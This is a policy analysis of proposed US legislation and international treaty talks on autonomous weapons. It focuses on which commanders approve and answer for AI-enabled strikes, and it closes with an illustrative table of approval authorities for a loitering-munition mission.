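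The Act's definition of an autonomous weapon is another problem. The Pentagon's definition covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets by themselves, while the Act's covers those that can identify, select *or* engage them. A missile that homes in on a vehicle chosen by a soldier might therefore count as autonomous under the Act, because it completes the engagement without further help. The Act exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they cannot function as autonomous ones, so the word "or" could mean that many AI-guided missiles need approval from the Pentagon's top officials. The drafters probably did not intend this, since their definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes some that identify targets.

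Section 10 lifts the command rules for some defensive systems. The exemption applies when there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception and death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. A gun that only shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds would normally qualify. A Patriot battery might not, because it can also shoot down aircraft with people on board. This distinction is sensible, because a mistake about a rocket usually does less harm than a mistake about an airliner. But if the Patriot does not qualify, (C) would still require a commander to be in control during the raids its automatic mode is meant for.

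This exemption is carelessly worded. It covers systems used exclusively against incoming munitions, or unmanned aircraft systems. As written, it exempts drones themselves if they meet the conditions on time and injury, though the drafters probably meant defences against drones. Mines are exempt without these conditions, even though a mine can kill someone no commander has seen.

The exemptions in Section 10 matter most for software at headquarters. They cover autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so they may include much of the software that has changed US targeting most. In a sworn declaration described by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the xAI chatbot Grok contributed to work in the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI targeting platform. US forces used that work to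 deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war.

If Maven recommended a building, a commander accepted the recommendation and an aircraft dropped an ordinary guided bomb, the Act would probably not require a designated commander. The Act would require one if an AI-guided drone attacked the same building on the same recommendation. But the software would have the same influence on the choice of target in both cases, and a commander who accepts hundreds of recommendations a day may exercise less judgement than one who launches a single drone.

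Targeting software is arguably part of the weapon system it serves. The Act's description of covered systems supports this argument because it includes recommending "courses of action", which is more typical of headquarters software than of missiles. But the Act exempts systems that are not weapons, which weakens the argument. The exemption also weakens the limits on AI surveillance in section 7, since surveillance software is rarely a weapon.

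### What the rival bills would do

The Senate Armed Services Committee chose different language for its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 on 10 June, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Liang reports that its rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The rules also draw on a bill by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

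Kelly contributed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". The committee's text requires that these systems be designed and used in a way that enables commanders and operators to exercise this responsibility over the use of force. Kelly's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines it as the *ability* of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's situation, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law.

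Schiff's bill requires a particular officer to exercise control, while Kelly's HALO Act requires a weapon that some officer could control. An engineer can test whether a weapon meets Kelly's requirement before it is used. But if a drone then destroys a bus, proof that it had a working stop button does not establish who was responsible for pressing it.

Kelly's bill also heavily qualifies its demands, requiring the department to provide for supervision and intervention only to the maximum extent practicable and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a drone with no data link and then argue that supervision was inappropriate for that design. The bill's one strong check is that the Pentagon's testing director would have to certify any weapon that selects and engages targets without supervision before the department could field it. But the testing office may struggle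 to do this work. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and the committee's bill also relies on it to test these systems.

The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), tries to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by sorting weapons into two levels. A weapon belongs to Level 1 if a malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and to Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These levels rank weapons by danger but do not specify the level of human judgment each requires. A commander who learns that a hunting drone is at Level 2 still does not know whether a captain may launch it or how closely anyone must watch it.

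The same bill requires personnel to monitor deployed autonomous weapons consistently. The department could use a weapon without continuous monitoring only if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This is a reasonable way to handle a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people. It puts the decision with the Secretary and Congress, far above any field commander.

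Press coverage made the committee's bill sound stricter than it is. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill's prohibition on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which is hardly a ban on the weapons because it covers only uses that lack such judgment. Liang says the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of the weapons, and the bill would have the Pentagon "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

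The committee's text would require records of how systems select targets, and a central repository of failures and near misses. These less prominent provisions are probably the most useful for accountability, since the records would help investigators reconstruct an attack. But neither the Kelly bill nor the Coons-Reed bill would require a matching hierarchy or a named commander, and Liang does not report either requirement in the committee's version.

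Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, took a third approach in the House. His July bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make any use of force with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled system subject to "human command responsibility". The bill does not define that phrase, which may not mean the same thing as the existing legal doctrine of command responsibility. It would also require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force.

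This suits a real chain of command better than designating a single commander does. In the valley, the brigade commander might authorise the mission, a captain might supervise it and an operator might have the power to stop it. Investigators would learn more from all three names than from the brigade commander's alone. Dividing responsibility this way risks letting each of the three blame the others for a failure. Beyer's bill also does not set the approval level, so the department could give all three jobs to the same lieutenant.

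Beyer's bill would also require, for five years, that a commander or operator verify every target with a second source, or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. A commander could do this for a building that Maven had recommended, but it is much harder with a drone that finds its target after launch, because a person would have to look at the target before the drone attacked. For such weapons, the rule comes close to requiring a human in the loop, even though another clause would accept only "human oversight". The bill would exempt missile defences and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. The Pentagon would have to report to Congress within a year on how far the procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would be valuable evidence for both sides.

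According to Liang, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill instructs the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but it is less detailed and leaves more to the department's discretion. The committee approved it on 5 June, the day President Trump ordered an update of the same directive. This approach lets specialists write the rules and revise them as weapons change, but it leaves the question of command to the department, which has not yet settled it.

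| | HALO Act | Senate committee's defence bill | Beyer bill | House committee's defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an attack | One designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Commanders and operators in general | Each person who authorises, supervises or terminates the use of force | Left to the Pentagon |
| Who may approve it | The same level as in operations without such weapons | No level specified | No level specified | Left to the Pentagon |
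| Main standard | The commander must exercise ultimate control | People must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | "Human command responsibility", with a second check on targets for five years | A revised directive |

Only the HALO Act deals with the level of command. It would be stronger if Beyer's list of jobs replaced its confusing definition. The rules could then match the ordinary hierarchy for each job, and the records would show who held each one.

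### The negotiated defence bill

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, based on its own bill and the one the House had passed on 22 July. The House version of this text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

Its titles on procurement and research contain several sections on autonomous systems. Section 113 covers standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones, section 226 covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and section 241 provides for a plan and report on reconnaissance units built around drones. No section heading in these two titles mentions human judgement, ultimate human responsibility or a designated commander.

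The negotiators may still have kept the Senate committee's rules. Coons and Reed wrote theirs as an addition to acquisition law, so the rules could appear among the bill's acquisition provisions or elsewhere in its later titles. It is therefore unclear whether "ultimate human responsibility" survived the negotiations. The bill was still a draft on 9 December, according to *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026).

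## Two views that matching the hierarchy is not enough

Some critics of a matching hierarchy object that software has begun to assign targets across a whole force, so the important choices no longer happen inside any one officer's unit. Their argument leads to a different hierarchy. Others object that when a weapon picks its target after launch, an officer of any rank is approving an attack on an unknown target. They want weapon limits that no commander could relax.

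### Software that works across units

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think the debate about autonomous weapons pays too much attention to drones. Inside a single drone, autonomy replaces the radio link to a pilot, so the drone can navigate, find a target and strike it on its own. But software that coordinates the drones also combines reports from many sensors, keeps aircraft out of each other's way, tracks whose drone is where and assigns tasks. Bondar and Mande call this orchestration and expect it to eventually handle the whole sequence from detection to attack.

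The war in Ukraine shows why armies want such software. By their account, drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine fields around 400 types. One small attack drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine tracks all this with a system called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now also carries live video, distinguishes friendly drones from enemy ones and prevents collisions.

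Bondar and Mande mention only in passing the example that matters most for the chain of command. They want American software that would let an Army reconnaissance drone call in a Navy loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target, then crashes into it) because the munition is closer. It is hard to say who commands that attack. The Army brigade that found the target has no authority over the munition, and the Navy officers who have that authority have never looked at the target. The lowest-ranking officer in command of both units may be a joint commander hundreds of miles away.

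A rule that copies the ordinary hierarchy gives poor guidance here. Without the software, the brigade would have asked for naval support and someone in the Navy would have agreed to provide it, so at least two people could have questioned the attack. If the software pairs the target with the munition in a second, neither step happens, and the rule does not specify whose approval should replace them.

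Bondar and Mande ask the Pentagon to change its definition of "autonomous weapon system" to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human action, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that directs the force. They do not argue for changing the hierarchy, but the case for doing so can be inferred from their description. If software chooses among the weapons of several units, no single unit's commander controls the choice, so the hierarchy would have to change to give someone that control.

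Their definition would also be hard to apply. Software that proposes targets for a commander to approve would fall outside the directive because it cannot engage anything by itself. But they also want the directive to cover any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill", which would include the same software and perhaps a program that decides which battery gets the next shells. A House amendment has clearer wording. It would require a policy on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including the choice of targets and weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

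### AI agents in headquarters

Software could also change a hierarchy by doing the work of its staff. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, could plausibly do much of what the intelligence, operations and fires officers did in the strike on the rocket launcher. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) lists combining data and ranking threats among the tasks AI systems can already do autonomously. A brigade might then manage with a much smaller headquarters, which would be easier to move and harder for an enemy to find.

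Staff officers cannot order an attack, so a brigade could replace most of them with AI agents and still comply with a rule that copied the ordinary chain of command. The brigade commander would approve strikes as before, but with fewer people around who might point out that a supposed launcher looks more like a fuel truck.

Agents might also make some levels of command look unnecessary. Armies have so many levels partly because one person can direct only a few subordinates at a time. If software can coordinate several hundred drones, a captain whose main job is to coordinate six crews may seem redundant. But cutting that level would also remove officers who discipline soldiers, notice when a crew is exhausted and tell the colonel when an order makes no sense.

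Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, want to keep people in command at every level. They would give AI more freedom to sort intelligence than to designate targets, and each designation would need immediate human approval. Three groups would share oversight. Designers would write the system's basic logic, operational commanders would set the limits of the mission, and supervisors in the field would watch the system in real time and be able to override it.

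The model improves on a matching hierarchy by including the designers, since engineers outside the operational chain determine what a weapon recognises as a target. The rest of the model is weaker because it depends on a working link to the machine at the moment of attack and on the claim that only human reasoning can weigh civilian harm, which Annett and Giordano assert but do not test.

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a simpler demand in June 2026. He said at a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that a human must remain the "final decider" however the military uses AI agents. This sets a low bar, because a tired colonel who approved a plan that agents had researched, written and checked would meet it, even if no one else had thought about the plan.

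### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is about to change its hierarchy anyway, for reasons that have more to do with buying drones than with who approves attacks. Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. It would go further than Bondar and Mande's June proposal to build the orchestration software inside an existing cross-service drone group, perhaps under a lower-ranking command.

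The Pentagon plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, according to the memo that Vincent obtained, ahead of the planned start on 1 October. The command still needs money as well as a statute, and Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the start-up funds depended on a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt. (Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority.)

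The effect on the chain of command depends on whether the new headquarters would only supply forces or also direct them. The public descriptions support both readings. Hegseth promised it "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy to recruit, train and equip, and the memo gives it the mission of building and sustaining unmanned capabilities. Both suggest a supplier. But *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth also said the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations". The memo's mission statement also includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could describe either job.

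*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command for it. This is weak evidence that it will direct operations. Combatant commands normally control their forces through such components, but Special Operations Command has them too and mainly supplies forces to other commands. Federal law has Special Operations Command train special forces and buy their specialized equipment, but puts each mission under the combatant commander of the region where it takes place, unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise.

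If the new command followed that pattern, little would change for a brigade in the Middle East. It would get its drones and crews from a different source, but the head of Central Command would still decide who may approve their attacks. If the new command directed forces itself, two four-star officers could have drones searching for targets in the same valley under different approval rules. Congress reorganised the chain of command in 1986 partly to end this sort of confusion.

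The command could also supply software and keep control of it. Its engineers might then decide how the software ranks targets and which units' drones it can task, and they could change both with an update during a war that another commander was running. The officer in charge of the supplying command would influence every attack the brigade made without giving it any orders. A statute that only separated supplying forces from directing them would not prevent this, so Congress should also require the regional commander's consent before anyone changes how targeting software behaves in that region.

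The Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command proposed by the Senate Armed Services Committee looks more clearly like a supplier. The committee's bill would permit but not require the Pentagon to create it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At a briefing in June, congressional officials said a four-star officer would acquire and integrate systems quickly, with limited powers to buy directly from the market. One official said the problem was how to generate these forces and "deliver those in a coherent way to combatant commanders". That description implies that other combatant commands would employ the forces and that the operational chain would not change.

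The same officials said that Ukraine and Russia had influenced the idea by creating separate forces for unmanned systems, Ukraine in 2024 and Russia in 2025. The committee also considered creating a new military service or leaving the job to the existing services, and one official called the debate "very long, very spirited". None of these options settles who approves an attack.

### How well the case for a new hierarchy holds up

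Armed forces have long worked across unit boundaries without redesigning the chain of command. A soldier can call for an aircraft from another service, and established procedures determine who approves the strike. Software that pairs the brigade's target with a Navy munition could work the same way: whoever holds engagement authority for that area would approve the target, and the software would only pick the means, as a fires officer does. This is a good reply as long as a person approves each target, but it fails once the software selects the target as well.

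The evidence from Ukraine also favours the ordinary hierarchy more than Bondar and Mande acknowledge. They report that each drone crew still has a commander who decides whether to attack, and that Delta grew out of what frontline soldiers needed, not out of a wish to let generals control everything. So the army with perhaps the best software of this kind still has a recognisable chain of command. Bondar and Mande are also inconsistent about how close full autonomy is, writing first that nobody has fielded drones that can do everything from start to finish by themselves, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

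No single system yet coordinates the whole US force, so the hierarchy problem will mostly arise over the next few years. The Pentagon made Maven the core of its joint command network in March 2026, but the services are building their own software on top of it or alongside it, and manufacturers sell programs that work only with their own drones.

A modest change might be enough when it arrives. A department could put each targeting program under a named commander, as it does with each battery of guns. That officer would approve the program's settings, be able to switch it off and answer for what it recommends or does. The natural choice is the lowest commander with authority over all the units the program can task. In the Army and Navy example, that would be a joint commander, who could not approve every pairing but could set the conditions under which the software may make them.

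### Why the Red Cross wants limits on the weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a user who activates an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. This is because the user sets it to attack whatever matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle.

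Since people must still judge whether their attacks are lawful, the ICRC concludes that a commander must assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, including under reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander who sends drones to hunt rocket launchers in a valley for an hour would have to consider the farm lorries that use the road at half past nine, and the launcher that may be parked beside a clinic by then. A large area and a long period create too many possibilities for anyone to assess.

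This is a serious problem for a matching hierarchy, because it keeps the same officer in charge even though that officer now knows much less. Sending the decision to a higher level would not help. A general who approves the hour-long hunt has no better idea than the officer which vehicle the drones will hit, and probably knows less about the valley.

The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, as an ICRC advocacy paper makes clear. It wants a treaty that bans some and restricts the rest. Applied to the brigade's drones, its proposals would work roughly like this:

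| What the ICRC proposes | What it would mean in the valley |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain | No drone whose targeting changes after launch in ways the brigade cannot predict |
| Ban weapons that target people | The drones may look for a launcher but not for its crew |
| Allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature | A rocket launcher qualifies, but a civilian lorry carrying rockets does not |
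| Limit the time, area and scale of use | The commander must set a short period, a small area and a maximum number of attacks |
| Keep the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects | No hunting near the villages |
| Require supervision and a way to intervene | An operator must be able to stop the drones, which may also have to disable themselves |

A tank is military by nature and is always a military object, but a bus becomes a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. If the soldiers get off and children get on, the bus is protected again, although it looks the same on a drone's sensors. A missile, radar or warship is much less likely to change status between a weapon's launch and its impact.

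Most current practice already falls within these limits. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, and a human supervises almost all of them. In August 2026 experts still knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to Al-Monitor (2026). So a ban on such weapons would come before armed forces depend on them. The ICRC notes that states also banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them widely. It fears that armed forces are now loosening their own restraints.

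### What states have agreed so far

States discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One calls for ensuring accountability under international law, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

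This is the closest thing to an international rule on the subject, but the principles are not binding. The phrase does not set a level of command or require the person who approves an attack to know the target, so the HALO Act would satisfy it, and current Pentagon policy probably would too. However, because the phrase includes the word "human", a force could not claim to follow the principle if it made a software agent a link in the chain, with authority over other units.

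An expert group then worked on more detailed language, and its draft report of July 2026 contains elements for a possible treaty. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the elements would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. They call for human judgement and control and list specific measures for achieving them. They would also have states test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions and make sure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in adequately predictable and reliable ways.

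The ICRC supports this text as a starting point but thinks it lacks two important rules, a ban on weapons that target people and the limit in earlier drafts that allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature. The ICRC suggests that without these rules, a treaty might do little more than restate existing law. This is the weak point of the negotiations, because the draft omits the provisions that would add most to commanders' existing duties.

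By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented members from opening treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

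Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". It was in one respect, because the group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its president addressed the UN Security Council three days after the conference ended, and the ICRC (2026) used the title of the published statement to insist that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

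Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states as supporters of a treaty, while Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort at the conference. They could try to negotiate outside the convention, as other states did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would not bind some of the countries most likely to use these weapons on a large scale.

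### What the opponents of new limits reply

Russia argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. The argument from existing law has some force, because the ICRC bases much of its case on the same law. An attack may already be unlawful if the commander cannot assess what the weapon might strike. The ICRC replies that states need specific limits, because without them each commander will judge alone how large an area is too large.

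A more practical objection is that the limits would help an enemy who disguises military equipment. An army that moved its rockets in ordinary lorries would be safe from autonomous attack, but a soldier who saw rockets going into a lorry could still select it as a target and send a semi-autonomous missile after it. The limits would mainly hinder operations in which nobody can watch, such as strikes far behind enemy lines.

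Supervision is the hardest limit for armed forces to accept. CSIS describes the radio link as the critical weakness of today's drones, because an enemy can jam it and hills or distance can block it. Autonomy is most useful when the link fails, which is also when nobody can intervene. The ICRC proposal partly addresses this with weapons that destroy or disable themselves, but a drone that shuts down whenever its signal is jammed is of little use against an enemy able to jam it. However the rules are worded, governments will have to choose between supervision and the military advantage of weapons that keep working without a link.

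Outsiders would also struggle to verify the limits. The wreck of a drone that can switch modes may not show whether a person or the machine chose the target. Investigators would need the orders and the system's records, and those exist only if the force has rules about who sets the mode and who keeps the log.

Limits on weapons and rules for the chain of command work better together. A limit of one valley for one hour protects nobody until an officer turns it into an order, and if a captain can extend the hour to a day, the limit is only as good as the captain's judgement. The ICRC's proposals would add a set of decisions that no level of command may make, not even a general in an emergency. Cherry and Johnson would also keep these weapons mostly away from civilians, so they disagree with the ICRC largely over whether to trust commanders with that choice.

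### Where the views part

The disagreements over command rules come down to four questions:

- Can a commander exercise real judgement at the speed of these systems? A matching hierarchy depends on it. The ICRC thinks a commander can judge in advance, but only within tight limits, while the case for a new hierarchy assumes that at least some of the old approvals will be too slow.
- Do approval levels hold in wartime? Defenders of the present rules value a commander's freedom to move them. Supporters of a statute or a treaty worry that commanders will push approval downwards when they are in a hurry.
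- Does legal responsibility reach the commander whom the rules name? The Pentagon thinks the existing law already makes people answerable. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned in a joint appeal that the ICRC published in August that responsibility for errors is becoming harder to establish.
- Can a machine fill a subordinate's place? The comparison between sending a drone and giving a platoon its mission assumes that the drone will keep to its orders roughly as soldiers do. But soldiers can also ask what an order means, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful.

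## What the rules would have to say: a worked example

The HALO Act would leave the Secretary of Defense to write the mirrored rules, so no official text exists yet. The draft below, for a single operation, shows what they would have to contain. The operation and its approval levels are invented.

A brigade wants to open a path for helicopters at dawn. It sends 24 loitering munitions into a 6-by-4-kilometre box to destroy air-defence radars between 04:00 and 05:30. Each munition picks up radar signals, checks the source with a camera and attacks if the object matches a type in its library. An operator in the brigade's drone company can watch the video and call a munition off while the radio link works. Nobody has to approve each attack, so these are autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition.

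The box covers 24 square kilometres, or one square kilometre for each munition. The brigade's staff expect to find five radars there, and the order allows ten attacks, two for each radar. The other munitions are there to cover the ground and replace losses. A village with a clinic lies in the south-east corner. The western edge is the boundary with an allied brigade, whose patrols are already out on their side.

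Under this theatre's ordinary rules, the brigade commander may approve artillery and air strikes within the brigade's area. The division commander must approve any strike whose expected civilian harm exceeds a set limit, and any strike within 300 metres of a medical site. The mirrored rules have to apply both of these rules to the munitions.

### The table of authorities

In this draft, the "technical authority" is the office in the administrative chain that certifies the weapon.

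| Decision | Who decides in an ordinary strike | Who decides under the mirrored rules | What that person must be able to see | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the target class | Brigade commander, who approves particular radars | Brigade commander | The radar types in the library, the error rate in tests, and anything else in the box with a similar signal | Approved types, software version, legal advice |
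| Set the area and time | Brigade commander, for each strike's aim point and timing | Brigade commander, within the brigade's area | Villages, medical sites, roads, neighbouring units, and a harm estimate for the worst spot in the box | Coordinates, start and end times, the limit of ten attacks, the estimate |
| Launch | Battery commander, on the brigade commander's approval | Drone company commander, on the brigade commander's approval | The limits actually loaded on each munition, and the state of the airspace | Launch times, serial numbers, loaded limits |
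| Approve a doubtful target | Brigade commander, or division commander above the harm limit or near a medical site | The same | A current picture, the reason for the doubt, and the time left | The picture, the decision, the reason, the decider's name |
| Widen the limits | Brigade commander, by approving another strike; a higher or neighbouring commander outside the brigade's area | The same | The same facts as for the original area and time, covering the added ground or minutes | Old and new limits, the reason, which munitions confirmed the change |
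| Abort | Brigade commander, or anyone who sees immediate danger | The same, including the operator | Where every munition is, and whether it has obeyed | Time of the order, time each munition obeyed |
| Restart after a fault | No real counterpart | Nothing to copy. Draft rule: drone company commander for a mechanical fault; technical authority and brigade commander for a software fault | The fault log, and whether other munitions share the cause | The fault, the check, the name of whoever cleared it |
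| Change the software | No real counterpart | Nothing to copy. Draft rule: technical authority approves the version, brigade commander decides whether to use it | What changed, and test results for old and new behaviour | Both version numbers, the tests, both approvals |

For the first six decisions, the ranks carry over almost unchanged, so that part would be quick to write. The column on what each person must be able to see is much harder. One principle CNAS proposed in 2021 would require anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to have enough information about its expected performance, the target, the surroundings and the presence of civilians. A brigade commander who approves a rocket strike on one radar gets much of this from a single picture. To approve the box, the same commander needs test results for the munition and some idea of everything that might be in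 24 square kilometres over the next hour and a half, such as a civilian weather radar.

The commander also makes fewer and larger decisions, because one approval covers up to ten attacks. Five radars would normally require at least five approvals, spread over the morning, and the commander would have a chance to learn from each strike before approving the next.

Copying the ranks may therefore be too lenient. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the Army War College, US Army colonel Bell (2025) argues that controls should tighten as weapons become more autonomous, with a strong presumption against full autonomy except under strictly defined conditions. Bell would also take account of the type of conflict, the terrain and the target. A hunt for radars in open country is one of the easier cases by those criteria. Using the same 24 munitions over a city might justify a higher approval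 level, even where the ordinary rules let a brigade commander shell a single building. Copying the ranks exactly would rule that out, so a department would do better to treat the copied rank as a minimum.

### Restarts and software changes

When one gun in a battery misfires, its crew clear the fault and the other guns keep firing, because a fault in one gun usually reveals little about the others. Munitions that run the same software can share a fault. Suppose one of 24 such munitions starts its dive towards a water tanker and the operator stops it in time. The other 23 carry the same library and might make the same mistake, so whoever decides whether to restart that munition also has to decide whether to trust the rest.

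The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sensibly requires the force to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds in operation, until someone has reviewed it "at the appropriate level". But it does not specify that level for a brigade in the middle of a mission. Under the draft rules, the drone company commander may relaunch a munition after a purely mechanical fault, such as a stuck camera cover. A mistake in recognising targets grounds all 24 munitions until the technical authority finds the cause, which in practice ends a 90-minute mission.

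This rule is harsh, and it could leave the helicopters without a path, though the brigade could still fire artillery at any radars the munitions had already found. The alternative is to restart a weapon without knowing what went wrong. CNAS lists enemy hacking and spoofing among the possible causes of an unintended attack, along with poor design, weak testing and operator error. If an enemy has tampered with the munitions, a quick restart puts them back in the air without fixing the problem.

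Software changes raise a different problem, because they come from people outside the operation. Suppose that at ten o'clock the night before, the manufacturer offers a new version that can recognise a radar the enemy has only just begun to use. Air forces have some experience of this, since technical centres send them new data for missiles that home in on radars. An artillery brigade has no equivalent, because a software update doesn't change what its shells will hit.

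The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), written at the request of the French armed forces minister, allows commanders to change a mission but requires a regulated technical and operational process for a change to the weapon's field of employment. Moving the edge of the box by a kilometre would change the mission, but teaching the munitions to attack a new type of radar would change the weapon, and the brigade commander should not be able to do that alone.

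JSP 936 requires testers to check the old behaviour as well as the new after an update, because retraining can make a system worse at things it used to do well. The new version might recognise the new radar but start confusing an old one with a bus. According to the French committee, France already requires lawyers to review a weapon again during its service life if an innovation changes its functions enough to put their earlier opinion in doubt. Directive 3000.09 requires new senior reviews after large changes. But these rules do not help a brigade that has to decide at ten at night whether a change is large.

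The draft avoids this question by tying each approval to a software version. If anyone installs a new version, the brigade commander's approval lapses, and nobody may install one after launch. The commander can either fly the old version and accept that it will miss the new radar, or wait for the tests. The rule also excludes munitions that learn during the mission, because they would change their own targeting without anyone deciding that they should. The French committee similarly suggests that armed forces keep machine learning off-line so that they control both the data and the changes.

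A munition low on power may hand over a radar it has found to another munition, a smaller decision that also lacks a counterpart. The French committee would forbid the handover if it gave the second munition a task outside the original limits without prior approval from the chain of command. The draft adopts that rule, so handovers within the box need no new approval.

### Three events in the box

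At 04:35 a munition detects a radar 60 metres from the clinic. The order marks the clinic and bars unapproved attacks within 300 metres of it, so the munition keeps circling and sends its picture to the operator. The brigade commander cannot approve the attack, because both the ordinary rules and the mirrored rules reserve strikes this close to a medical site for the division commander. The division commander may approve the attack, refuse it or wait for the radar to drive away. If no answer comes, the munition may not attack.

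Mirroring works well in this case because the order marked the clinic. But suppose doctors opened the clinic in an empty school last week and nobody updated the map. The munition finds a good match, detects nothing that counts against it, and attacks. In an ordinary strike, the drone operator or the intelligence officer might have noticed an ambulance outside and said so.

The order therefore needs a ninth decision, on what counts as a doubtful target. Ordinary orders can leave much of this to the people involved, since any of them can raise a concern nobody foresaw. For the munitions, the brigade commander must define doubt before launch in terms that sensors can measure, such as the distance to the nearest building, the number of people in view or a poor match with the library. This definition is probably the most important line in the order, and a drafter who only copied the ordinary hierarchy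 would leave it out.

Once a doubtful target reaches a person, the brigade needs a routine for handling it. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, offers five draft procedures for units whose software recommends targets. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before deciding. In another, the legal officer runs through five set questions, starting with whether the target is lawful based on non-AI evidence. The other three flag suspect training data, require a second person's approval for riskier strikes and trigger a review afterwards.

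The legal officer's first question is the most useful one in the clinic example. In the article's imagined strike, the software reports a confidence of 0.94. From that score, the division commander could learn how closely the object resembles a stored radar profile, but nothing about who is in the building next door.

At 04:50 an enemy missile destroys the brigade's headquarters and kills the commander. The brigade's orders name a successor, the deputy commander at a second command post. In an ordinary battle, gun crews would finish any strike in progress and then wait for the deputy to approve another. The munitions, however, have 40 minutes left and can carry out their six remaining attacks without another order.

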